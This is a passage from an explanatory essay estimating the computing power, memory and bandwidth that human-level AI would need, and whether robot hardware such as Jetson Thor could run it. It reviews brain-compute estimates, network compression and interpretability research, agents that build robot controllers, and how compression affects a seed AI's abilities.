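| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
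| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One operation is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure allows for more complicated effects. Carlsmith thinks the total also covers the changes in synapses that make up learning, and that the brain's slower chemical signals add little to it.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1,000 trillion operations a second, is enough to do everything the brain does. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

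These figures estimate how much hardware is enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. The number of bricks in the existing bridge is enough to build another, but a better design might use far fewer.

Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation by comparing it with an image-recognition network. Such a network needs about a billion operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is roughly the rate at which humans recognize images. He guesses that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation, and that it uses about 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls both guesses "very made-up".

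Physics sets a much higher limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal computer of ordinary design could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second on the brain's 20 watts. The brain may not work like an ordinary computer, so Carlsmith doesn't treat this limit as certain.

Nobody knows which details of a neuron matter. Scaled up to the whole brain, one detailed model of a single neuron would require about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Scientists can't yet settle the question even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but no simulation behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

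Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, so he warns that his figures can't show which real machines would be good enough. He cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step.

### Byrnes's case for a gaming PC

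In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

Byrnes defines human level as being able to do science as well as John von Neumann. He also assumes that people have already spent about three years making such an AI more efficient after learning how to build it. The necessary algorithm does not exist yet, and he is confident that developing it will take important new ideas.

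Byrnes starts by treating the brain as an upper limit on the hardware needed. The brain did not evolve for science or programming, and it uses some of its capacity for things like smell, which an AI could do without. Byrnes expects leaving out such extras to save only about a factor of two. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says that chess seems to take all of a person's intelligence, yet a computer can play it at a superhuman level with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but says nobody knows how much better.

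Byrnes takes Carlsmith's lower figure of 10¹⁴ synapses and thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1. He settles on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes reaching synapses each second and counts one operation for each, so his upper limit is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 100 trillion operations a second. The RTX 4090 can do about 83 trillion.

Byrnes considers this limit generous because an AI would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that a direct approach could need 100 times less computation than simulating neurons, but he doesn't justify that number.

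An example he added in December 2025 gives some idea of how much less computing power an approximate imitation might need than an exact one. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, about 1,000 times as fast as the console.

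### How much does an adult know?

An AI also needs memory for what it has learned. Byrnes estimates how much an adult brain stores by comparing it with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020:

1. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores things that a language model also knows, such as grammar and celebrity gossip.
2. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which would probably fit into 100 GB after compression.
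3. GPT-3 knows perhaps 100 times as much of this kind as any person, so a person's share is about 1 GB.
4. If 1 GB fills a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB.

The weakest step is the factor of 100, which is a guess. If a person knew a tenth as much as GPT-3, the answer would be 100 GB. A reader also objected that the comparison assumes what it is meant to prove, because GPT-3 could not do everything a person can do with language. Its size therefore does not show how much memory human ability requires.

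In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB after another reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates the text would take about 3 GB in compact form, but possibly much more, since Peek could also memorise telephone directories.

He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, because he had already left room for error. But it matters a lot for the RTX 4090, whose 24 GB of memory can hold 10 GB but not 100 GB. The card would have to fetch the rest from the PC's main memory, which is much slower.

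Even 100 GB is far fewer bits than the brain has synapses. If 10 GB is right, the brain has about 1,000 synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes suggests that this is because synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex also has hundreds of thousands of small units, each of which probably has to learn to detect edges separately. A computer can store that skill once and apply it to the whole image.

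Finally, Byrnes thinks the RTX 4090 very likely has enough memory bandwidth. It reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it could go through a 10 GB store 100 times a second. That is especially likely to be enough because people don't search their whole memory for every thought. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing, and then see the resemblance at once.

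### Why do forecasters expect more?

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect a human-level AI to need far more computing power than Byrnes' limit. When he wrote his post, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times that limit. A later copy of the page, Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019), shows a median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from 126 forecasts.

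The forecasters are very uncertain, though. In their combined forecast, there is a 50% chance that the figure is between 3.5 × 10¹⁴ and 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and a 25% chance that it is below 3.5 × 10¹⁴, which is only slightly more than Thor's speed.

Byrnes suspects that many of the forecasters assume no major improvement in algorithms. They may also have a less demanding AI in mind, since an enormous language model might pass the Metaculus test by brute force without being able to do von Neumann's work. The terms of the question, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019), also allow for a full brain emulation, which would probably need much more computing than a program written for the purpose. The median is therefore only weak evidence against Byrnes's estimate.

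### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain-like hardware, makes a stronger objection. He accepts that the brain may store far less information than its synapses could hold, but argues that information stored more compactly takes more work to use.

Cannell's example is a computer model of a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can store the whole scene, but it has to use all its parameters to work out what is at a single point. A large lookup table takes up much more space but can retrieve that information in a few steps. He thinks the brain resembles the table, and that a computer would need a similarly large network to think as efficiently.

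Such a network would suit a GPU badly, because a single mind would use each parameter only once per read. Cannell estimates that the chip would have to read about one byte per operation:

bandwidth needed = 10¹⁴ operations per second × 1 byte = 10¹⁴ bytes per second

An RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes a second, so supplying the bandwidth alone would take 100 cards. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of about 4,200 cards.

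The arithmetic would also increase, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Cannell estimates that the GPU would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴ if it treated the missing connections as zeros and multiplied by those too.

### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes replies that if the brain used so many synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He compares the parts of the brain that handle language and ideas, working for 0.3 seconds, with GPT-3 making one prediction and learning from it. Cannell did the same calculation with different assumptions:

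| | Byrnes | Cannell |
|---|---|---|
| Language areas of the brain, 0.3 seconds | 3 trillion operations | 0.3 trillion |
| GPT-3, one prediction and one learning step | 0.3 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

Byrnes calculates that GPT-3 is ten times as efficient as the brain, while Cannell concludes that the two are about equal, given the uncertainty. Byrnes's figure for the number of operations GPT-3 needs is too low, because at two operations per parameter a prediction takes 0.35 trillion, not counting any learning. But even with Cannell's figures, the brain is less than three times as efficient as GPT-3, which is a small advantage for using 1,000 synapses per bit.

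This answer has two weaknesses. It treats a prediction by GPT-3 as equal to a human thought, although GPT-3 was much less capable than a person. It also counts operations, while Cannell's estimate of 100 cards depends on how many bytes the chip has to read.

Cannell adds that the brain learns from far less text than GPT-3 does, which he attributes to the brain's larger network. Byrnes accepts that spare capacity helps with learning but thinks it matters little for most of the work of running an AI.

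### What would decide between them?

The disagreement is over how much extra work a compact network has to do. Researchers could test this by building a large, sparsely connected network and a small, dense one with the same abilities, then measuring the operations and bytes each needs per answer. If the small network needed hundreds of times more, Cannell would be right.

Existing results suggest that there is a trade-off between memory and speed, but that a little extra memory can greatly reduce how much a model has to read. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts needed about 30% more memory than a dense one to store the same facts, but read far less from memory. Bukhari and colleagues stored π0.5 at 4 bits instead of 16, which halved its memory use on Thor but made it about 15% slower.

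The two results make it doubtful that an efficient network has to be as large as the brain, but neither involves a size difference close to a thousandfold or measures human-level reasoning.

Neuroscience could also help, because the cortex consists of many similar units. If researchers understood what one unit does, they could write a program to do the same job and measure its memory use and speed. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, notes that there are dozens of conflicting theories about how these units work.

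Until then, 75% seems a high probability for a conclusion that rests on so many guesses. Byrnes lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with much larger computers.

### Would Jetson Thor be enough?

Thor does about 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is two and a half times Byrnes's limit but a quarter of Carlsmith's central figure. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers in networks where the chip can skip half the calculations.

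| | Byrnes | Cannell | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 100 trillion | 100,000 trillion | 250 trillion |
| Memory | 10 to 100 GB | 100,000 GB, at one byte per synapse | 128 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1,000 GB/s is plenty | 100,000 GB/s | 273 GB/s |

If Byrnes is right about 10 GB, Thor is probably enough. It could read all 10 GB about 27 times a second, or eight times during a 0.3-second thought. NVIDIA's smaller T4000 might also be enough. According to the company's preliminary specifications, it has 64 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as Thor, and draws at most 70 watts. Its rating works out to about 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

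A 100 GB store would fit on Thor, though not on the RTX 4090, but Thor could read all of it fewer than three times a second. In the 0.3 seconds a thought takes, Thor could read only 82 GB. Human-speed thinking would then depend on leaving most of the memory unread during each thought, as Byrnes believes people do. If each thought used only a tenth of the store, Thor could read that part 27 times a second.

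If Cannell is right, a robot could not carry the hardware. It would need about 370 Thors to supply the bandwidth and 780 to hold the synapses. At full power, 370 Thors would draw 48 kW and drain a humanoid's 2 kWh battery in two and a half minutes.

Byrnes doesn't consider energy important. In his exchange with Cannell, he points out that a computer using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost only about $2 an hour to run. That is a good answer for a computer plugged into the wall, but a robot carrying one would drain its battery in six minutes.

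### What about language models?

None of this shows that a language model could reach human level on Thor. Byrnes's estimate is for a different kind of AI, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he says he does not expect language models to reach that level at all.

Today's language models also differ from these estimates in how much memory and arithmetic they use. Byrnes's 100 trillion operations a second would be enough for Mistral Large 4 to write 1,000 tokens a second, but the model's parameters, even at 4 bits each, take up five times his higher memory limit. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forum post on recent AI progress, puts a ten-year-old's brain at about 1,000 trillion operations a second and a frontier model at perhaps 0.4 trillion per token. At 50 tokens a second, that model would do only a fiftieth as much arithmetic as the child's brain.

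So if current models fall short of people, too little arithmetic per second is probably not the reason. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, predicted in the 1990s that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. By Byrnes's estimate, the hardware arrived on time, but the algorithm Byrnes has in mind did not.

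A language model would also need more memory than Byrnes's figures suggest, because its parameters take up more memory than the useful information they hold. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, storing 10 GB of knowledge would take 40 billion parameters, or 40 GB at 8 bits each. That would fit on Thor, though a dense model of this size could generate at most about seven tokens a second. Storing 100 GB would take 400 billion parameters, or 400 GB, which is three times Thor's memory.

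## Could better understanding or AI-assisted design make models far smaller?

Better understanding or AI-assisted design might make models far smaller, but so far these approaches have worked only for narrow tasks. Researchers have turned a few dozen small networks into short programs, and AI agents have built controllers for single robot jobs such as putting pins into holes. Nobody has turned a language model into a short program. Nobody knows how small a human-level model could be, and guesses range from a room full of data-centre GPUs to an office computer from the 1980s.

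### A network that adds with angles

The best-understood example is a network that does clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer, and its dimensions imply about 226,000 parameters.

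The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these but failed on the rest, and only after about 10,000 passes through the training data did it get nearly all the others right. By studying its weights, they worked out how it adds two numbers such as 100 and 50:

1. It turns each number into an angle on a dial and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. On one dial, for example, adding 1 to a number turns the pointer by 14/113 of a full circle.
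2. It combines these values to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together, using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer from 0 to 112, it calculates the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle of that answer. For 37 the difference is zero, so the cosine has its highest value, 1.
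4. It does this on five dials that turn at different speeds, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

If all five dials count equally, the total is:

score of answer c = sum of cos(2πk × (a + b − c) ÷ 113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The network needs several dials because neighbouring answers can get almost the same score on a single dial. On a dial that turns by only 1/113 of a circle per step, 37 would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998. With the five dials, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

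Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the calculation. Removing the five frequencies left the network doing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

At 16 bits per parameter, the network is about 450 KB. A table of all 12,769 answers would fit into 11 KB, and the expression "(a + b) % 113", which computes the same answers in many programming languages, is 13 characters long. A smaller network might also have learned the task, so understanding alone doesn't account for the whole difference. But a network can be thousands of times larger than the rule it has learned.

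Finding such rules is slow. Multiplication on the same kind of clock remained poorly understood until more than three years later, when *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network first turns multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had looked for the dials that explain addition and found a jumble of frequencies, which becomes a few clear ones once the numbers are ordered by their exponents.

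### Turning networks into programs

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a small internal memory.

1. It looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same results, and rounds any weight that is almost a whole number.
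3. It records the memory's contents as the network runs, and checks whether they fall into separate clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that describe how these bits or numbers change, and writes them out as a Python program.

In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, the memory forms four clusters, one for each combination of the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The resulting program is the method children learn for adding on paper, and Michaud and colleagues proved that it works for binary numbers of any length.

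MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write a program from examples, solved 30. The tasks were simple, such as adding the last five numbers in a list, and Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

### Why not do this to a language model?

MIPS needs the network's memory to have a limited number of distinct states. It failed on tasks such as finding the most common number in a list, because the networks tracked the count with a continuously varying quantity. The largest memory in the benchmark held 81 numbers, while a language model works with thousands of continuous values for every token. Michaud and colleagues left transformers and larger networks to future work.

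A program extracted from a language model would also be harder to check. A program for adding binary numbers is either right or wrong, but a sentence can have many good continuations, so the extracted program could only be more or less similar to the original model.

Explaining one network also doesn't necessarily explain another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks learned different ways of doing clock addition, depending on their training settings. A language model learns a huge number of skills, and each could be learned in several different ways.

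The need to store facts sets a firmer limit on how small a model can be. One rule gives the answers to all 12,769 sums, but a program that replaced a language model would still have to store facts such as people's birth dates one by one, because no rule generates them.

### How short can a description be?

Some researchers are trying to measure how much a network could shrink without first working out how it functions. They start from the idea of description length:

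description length = bits needed for the model + bits needed to correct its mistakes

A table of the clock sums and the 13-character program both get every sum right, but the table takes about 87,000 bits and the program about 100, so the program is the better description. A model that gets a few sums wrong can also be a good description if it is short enough, because correcting a few answers takes little space.

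The Kolmogorov complexity of a result is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No method can find this program in every case. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that developers could still give a transformer a training goal that rewards short descriptions of any kind. As the transformer gets larger, the best solution under this goal comes within a fixed number of bits of the shortest possible description.

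Shaw and colleagues built a compact solution to a simple task by hand. It scored well on their training objective, as it should have, but standard training methods failed to reach it from random weights, the usual starting point. Much smaller networks may therefore exist for many tasks without anyone knowing how to train them. A short program can also run slowly, so a compact solution doesn't guarantee that a robot will react in time.

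Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, instead measured how much freedom a trained network leaves in its weights. If many nearby settings work equally well, the weights can be stored roughly. In simplified form:

bits per parameter ≈ (λ ÷ number of parameters) × log₂(1 ÷ acceptable increase in loss)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the parameters have more freedom to vary. In a model with no spare freedom, λ would be half the number of parameters. If λ were actually a tenth of that, the model would need only a tenth as many bits.

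The researchers estimated λ for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at different stages of training, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. That is a large increase, meaning the model typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability. Over much of the training, the number of different values needed for each weight rose linearly with λ, and models became harder to compress as they learned more.

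This may eventually let developers tell how close a compressed model is to its limit, but Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates of λ depend on the settings used and probably differ from the true values. The limit would also apply only to compressing that one network, so a different network with the same abilities could be smaller.

A related approach tries to split a network into its separate mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines these as the set of components that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input. If this worked on a large model, a robot might load only the components it needed at any given moment.

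### Searching for a smaller design

A developer doesn't have to understand a network to find a smaller one. MIPS, for example, begins with an automatic search through about 75 million possible network shapes. It trains five networks of each shape it tries, moving to larger shapes until one network learns the task perfectly, then works back towards the smallest shape that succeeds. For 16 of the 62 tasks, a memory of a single number was enough.

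This would take far too much computation for a language model, because each attempt would be a full training run. A search can instead start from a trained model and try replacing its parts with versions that need less computation or memory. If the model has 80 layers and each has ten possible replacements, there are 10⁸⁰ combinations, too many to test. The search therefore tests each replacement separately, estimates how much it worsens the model's performance, and uses those estimates to choose the best combination that fits the available memory. NVIDIA's Puzzle applies this kind of search to large language models.

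The result still keeps most of the original's design. Such a search can find layers that use more computation than they need, but it won't show that a network is using 226,000 parameters to do simple addition.

### AI agents that build controllers

A large AI could also build a controller for a robot without having to fit on the robot. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software on their own. The researchers, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, used eight workstations, each with two robot arms and one RTX 5090 graphics card.

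People help set up each task by recording a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. The agents use these recordings to write software that recognises success, resets the scene after each attempt and keeps the arms within safe limits. To check whether a pin is in its hole, for example, the software compares the camera image, the height of the gripper and the force on it.

The agents then work on their own, reading research papers, changing the training software, testing the new controller on the arms and studying what went wrong. Each agent has its own robot, and the agents share their code so they can adopt each other's improvements. In one run, the most useful idea was to penalise movements that strayed too far from recorded demonstrations, which raised the success rate by almost 11 percentage points.

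The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. Eight robots working in parallel learned the pin task in about 40 minutes, while one robot took more than an hour and a half. Token use grew faster than the number of robots.

The 99% figure counts a task as a success if the robot completes it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99%. In these experiments the robot can respond to its earlier failures, which is a useful skill, but the figure doesn't mean that it almost always succeeds on the first try.

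The experiments also show why testing on real hardware matters. Xiao and colleagues compared three models. When the agents controlled the block with hand-coded rules instead of a trained network, all three models solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the robot's own movements were less predictable.

A finished controller runs 30 times a second on the workstation's graphics card, and the large language model no longer has to direct each movement. The card is much less hardware than a frontier model needs, but it draws too much power for most robots. The agents were aiming for a high success rate rather than a small controller, so a smaller computer might also work.

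Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls the examples "suggestive at best" in issue 463 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He points out that the method only works on tasks that software can score and reset automatically. Resetting a kitchen after a robot has cooked dinner in it is harder than resetting a pin box.

For a robot with human-level AI, this approach could supply many of the skills it uses every day. The notes the agents wrote on the pin task also helped them with a new task, plugging graphics cards into a motherboard, so later controllers may take less work. But each new controller still takes time and many practice attempts, so in an emergency such as a pan fire, the robot has to rely on the skills it already has.

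### Could human-level AI run on a 286?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, as saying that a superintelligence could probably run human-level thought at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with less precise control of movement. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if people eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though he thinks getting close could take a hundred or a thousand years.

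Byrnes knows of no written argument for the claim about the 286. He cites the objection that the chip is too slow to process video. A 286 runs at roughly 10 million clock cycles a second. A camera image of 448 by 448 pixels, the size π0.7 uses, has about 200,000 pixels, so just three operations per pixel at 20 images a second would take 12 million operations a second. A robot could use smaller images, but it would also need further operations to think about what they show.

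Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, about 1/600 of Byrnes's lower estimate of how much an adult knows. He suspects that 16 MB is too little for a world as complicated as ours, and that the chip is too slow to make up for it by working things out again each time.

Only far smaller sizes can be ruled out with much confidence. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* argues that a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 KB of memory, could not speak fluently because a plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 76 KB. Compressing the list would make it fit but leave little room for the words' meanings. A top supercomputer, which is 2.4 trillion times faster, is almost certainly powerful enough, according to the post.

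### Nesov and Monroe on a gaming card

In 2023, Vladimir Nesov and Gerald Monroe argued online about the less extreme case of whether human-level AI could run on an RTX 2070, a 2018 gaming card with 8 GB of memory.

Nesov wouldn't rule out far smaller models. He argues that general intelligence is a level of competence, not a particular calculation that programmers have to speed up. People will probably build the first human-level AIs in a hurry, without a theory of how they should work. Those AIs could then do the equivalent of centuries of human thinking about the theory, and design a completely different system for the card.

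Monroe replies that every kind of engineering runs into limits. He estimates that a machine equivalent to a human brain would need a large number of H100s, and compares them with the gaming card:

| | Starting point | RTX 2070 | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 80 H100s, 316,640 trillion operations a second | 60 trillion | about 5,300 times |
| Memory | 800 H100s, 64,000 GB | 8 GB | 8,000 times |

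The two rows use different numbers of cards. With 800 cards in both, computing speed would need to fall by a factor of about 53,000. With 80 in both, memory would need to fall by a factor of 800. Monroe thinks removing unneeded connections and using lower precision might save a factor of about 100, which falls short in every case.

This inconsistency matters less than his starting assumption of a brain-scale machine. Nesov argues that a better design wouldn't need one. Byrnes estimates that an adult's knowledge fits into 10 GB, which would make the card only slightly too small. Jetson Thor has 16 times as much memory as the card, so even Monroe's 64,000 GB would need to shrink only 500-fold to fit.

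Monroe also compares AI to the steam engine. The first steam engines turned about 0.5% of their heat into work, so no later engine could be more than 200 times as efficient. Nesov answers that this limit comes from physics, and that we have no comparable theory of how much computing general intelligence takes. He is right that Monroe can't prove such a limit for AI, but the lack of a known limit isn't evidence that a huge improvement is possible.

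They also disagree about how an AI would find the better design. Monroe expects the AI to need many rounds of building and testing, while Nesov thinks good enough simulations could replace most of them. The two agents that solved ENPIRE's block task in simulation but not in reality are weak evidence for Monroe's view, though a far more capable AI might build better simulators.

Monroe doubts that the card could process images and respond fast enough to control a robot. Nesov replies that he is talking about the ability to think, and that an AI could be dangerous without controlling a robot. Even if he is right about thinking, a robot would need more computing power than thinking alone requires, to handle its cameras and movements.

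### What do Go and chess show?

Nesov's strongest example is the board game Go. He says that networks with 50 million parameters play it well, while language models with 400 billion are poor imitations of the people who play at that level. The Go networks are 8,000 times smaller, which happens to match the reduction in memory Monroe considers unlikely. Byrnes adds numbers to Christiano's comparison of chess with an insect's brain, saying that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

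Such networks show that a skill that seems to require great intelligence may need very few parameters. But a Go network can only play Go, while the language model's 400 billion parameters also cover cooking, law and French grammar. That is enough parameters for 8,000 networks of 50 million each, so if human-level work took 8,000 separate skills of this size, specialised networks would need just as many parameters in total.

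Go and chess are also unusually easy to learn by practice. A program can play millions of games against itself, the rules never change, and the result is always clear. ENPIRE's agents had to write their own scoring and reset software before they could do anything similar with a robot arm.

A small network doesn't necessarily need little computing either. A Go network typically applies the same weights at each of the board's 361 points:

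operations per position ≈ 2 × 50 million × 361 ≈ 36 billion

That is more than a third of what Mistral Large 4 needs for a token, and a strong program may examine 1,000 positions before it moves. Jetson Thor could do the arithmetic for all 1,000 in about 0.14 seconds. Even at 10 million operations a second, a 286 would take an hour for one position and six weeks for a move. At 8 bits per parameter, the network would also take up 50 MB, three times the most memory a 286 can use.

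Chess still offers some support for Yudkowsky's view. Home computers of the 1980s could beat most casual players using hand-written rules and a search through possible moves, without a neural network. This fits Nesov's argument that very different calculations can produce the same competence. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests measuring how little memory and speed a computer needs to play chess or Go at expert level. The result would show how little hardware a single skill needs, but not how many skills a person has or how much they overlap.

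A robot also doesn't have to keep all its skills in memory at once. Monroe suggests storing specialised models on a drive and loading them when needed. He thinks they might take up hundreds of terabytes, but 8,000 networks the size of the Go player would need only 400 GB at 8 bits per parameter. A drive that reads 5 GB a second could load one in a hundredth of a second. The robot would still need a more general model to choose the right one and work out what to do when none fits.

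## What would a self-improving system lose in a robot-sized version?

A self-improving AI that moved into a robot would lose most of its ability to improve itself, because building a better successor takes far more computing power than a robot can carry. If it also had to shrink to fit, its average test scores might barely change, but it would probably make more mistakes in rare and difficult cases, and it would not always behave like the original.

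Some of these losses come from compressing the model and others from the robot's small computer. Even a full copy would think slowly on that computer and could not train a successor there.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion" dates from the 1960s. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. He expected the first version to be weak, so its programmers would do most of the work while the AI improved small parts of itself for which they had supplied a clear measure of success. As it became more intelligent, it would be able to understand and redesign larger parts.

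LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a self-improving system as one that rewrites its own source code without human help. Most of the ability of today's AI is in its learned parameters, so a seed AI would improve itself mainly by training new models. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) examines how limits on computation restrict self-improvement.

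Yudkowsky distinguishes weak self-improvement from strong. Human culture is weak self-improvement, because knowledge grows while the brains that produce it stay the same. In strong self-improvement, each improvement can also make the AI better at finding the next one. A robot with fixed parameters could still improve itself weakly by taking notes and writing new control programs, but strong self-improvement requires changing the model itself.

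He also lists the ability to absorb new hardware as an advantage of AI over people. A successful project might buy or rent hundreds of times more computing power for its AI, whereas moving the AI into a robot would reduce the computing power it has.

### Which cases get worse?

A good average score can hide serious losses. Hooker, Courville and colleagues showed this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), using networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. They trained 30 networks for each version, then counted how many categories gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average, and how many pictures the compressed networks usually labeled differently from the originals.

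| Version | Accuracy | Categories that shifted | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | | |
| Half of the weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only four points but shifted accuracy in almost two thirds of the categories. Some categories did better than average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

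Part of this is chance, because Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, at which about 50 of the 1,000 categories would seem to shift even if compression had no effect. The 58 shifts after rounding to 16 bits therefore mean very little. Rounding to 16 bits also changed the usual label of about 2,000 pictures, so much of the last column is probably ordinary variation between networks. Heavy pruning clearly caused more change than that, and rounding to 8 bits only slightly more.

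The affected pictures were difficult even for the original networks, which labelled about 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected pictures needed a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. A fifth of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, so not every change was a real mistake. Pruned networks also performed worse on pictures with blur, noise or fog, which a robot's cameras will often encounter.

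### The same score with different answers

Language models show a similar problem. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six ways of rounding and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

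Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of a model's top two answers. Rounding adds small errors to these probabilities, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers. Near-ties are more common when the model is wrong. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama 2 70B's average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

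With one 4-bit method, this model changed 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. Suppose a model with the same rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000:

1. It changes 30 of the 600 right answers, and all of these become wrong.
2. It changes 52 of the 400 wrong answers. If half of these land on the right option, it gains 26.
3. Its score falls from 600 to 596, but 56 answers have flipped.

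Flips were more common in tasks with several steps. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, two rounding methods flipped 12 to 30% of the answers, compared with 2 to 4% on simple trivia questions. Models with many flips also did significantly worse in open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4, so the changes don't simply cancel out. Larger models had fewer flips, and the models in this study are now old, so the rates may be lower today.

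The robot could also treat a small margin as a warning. When its two best options are nearly tied, it could wait or, if it has a connection, ask the original model. This would not catch every mistake, because a compressed model can also be confidently wrong.

### Reasoning, long texts and other languages

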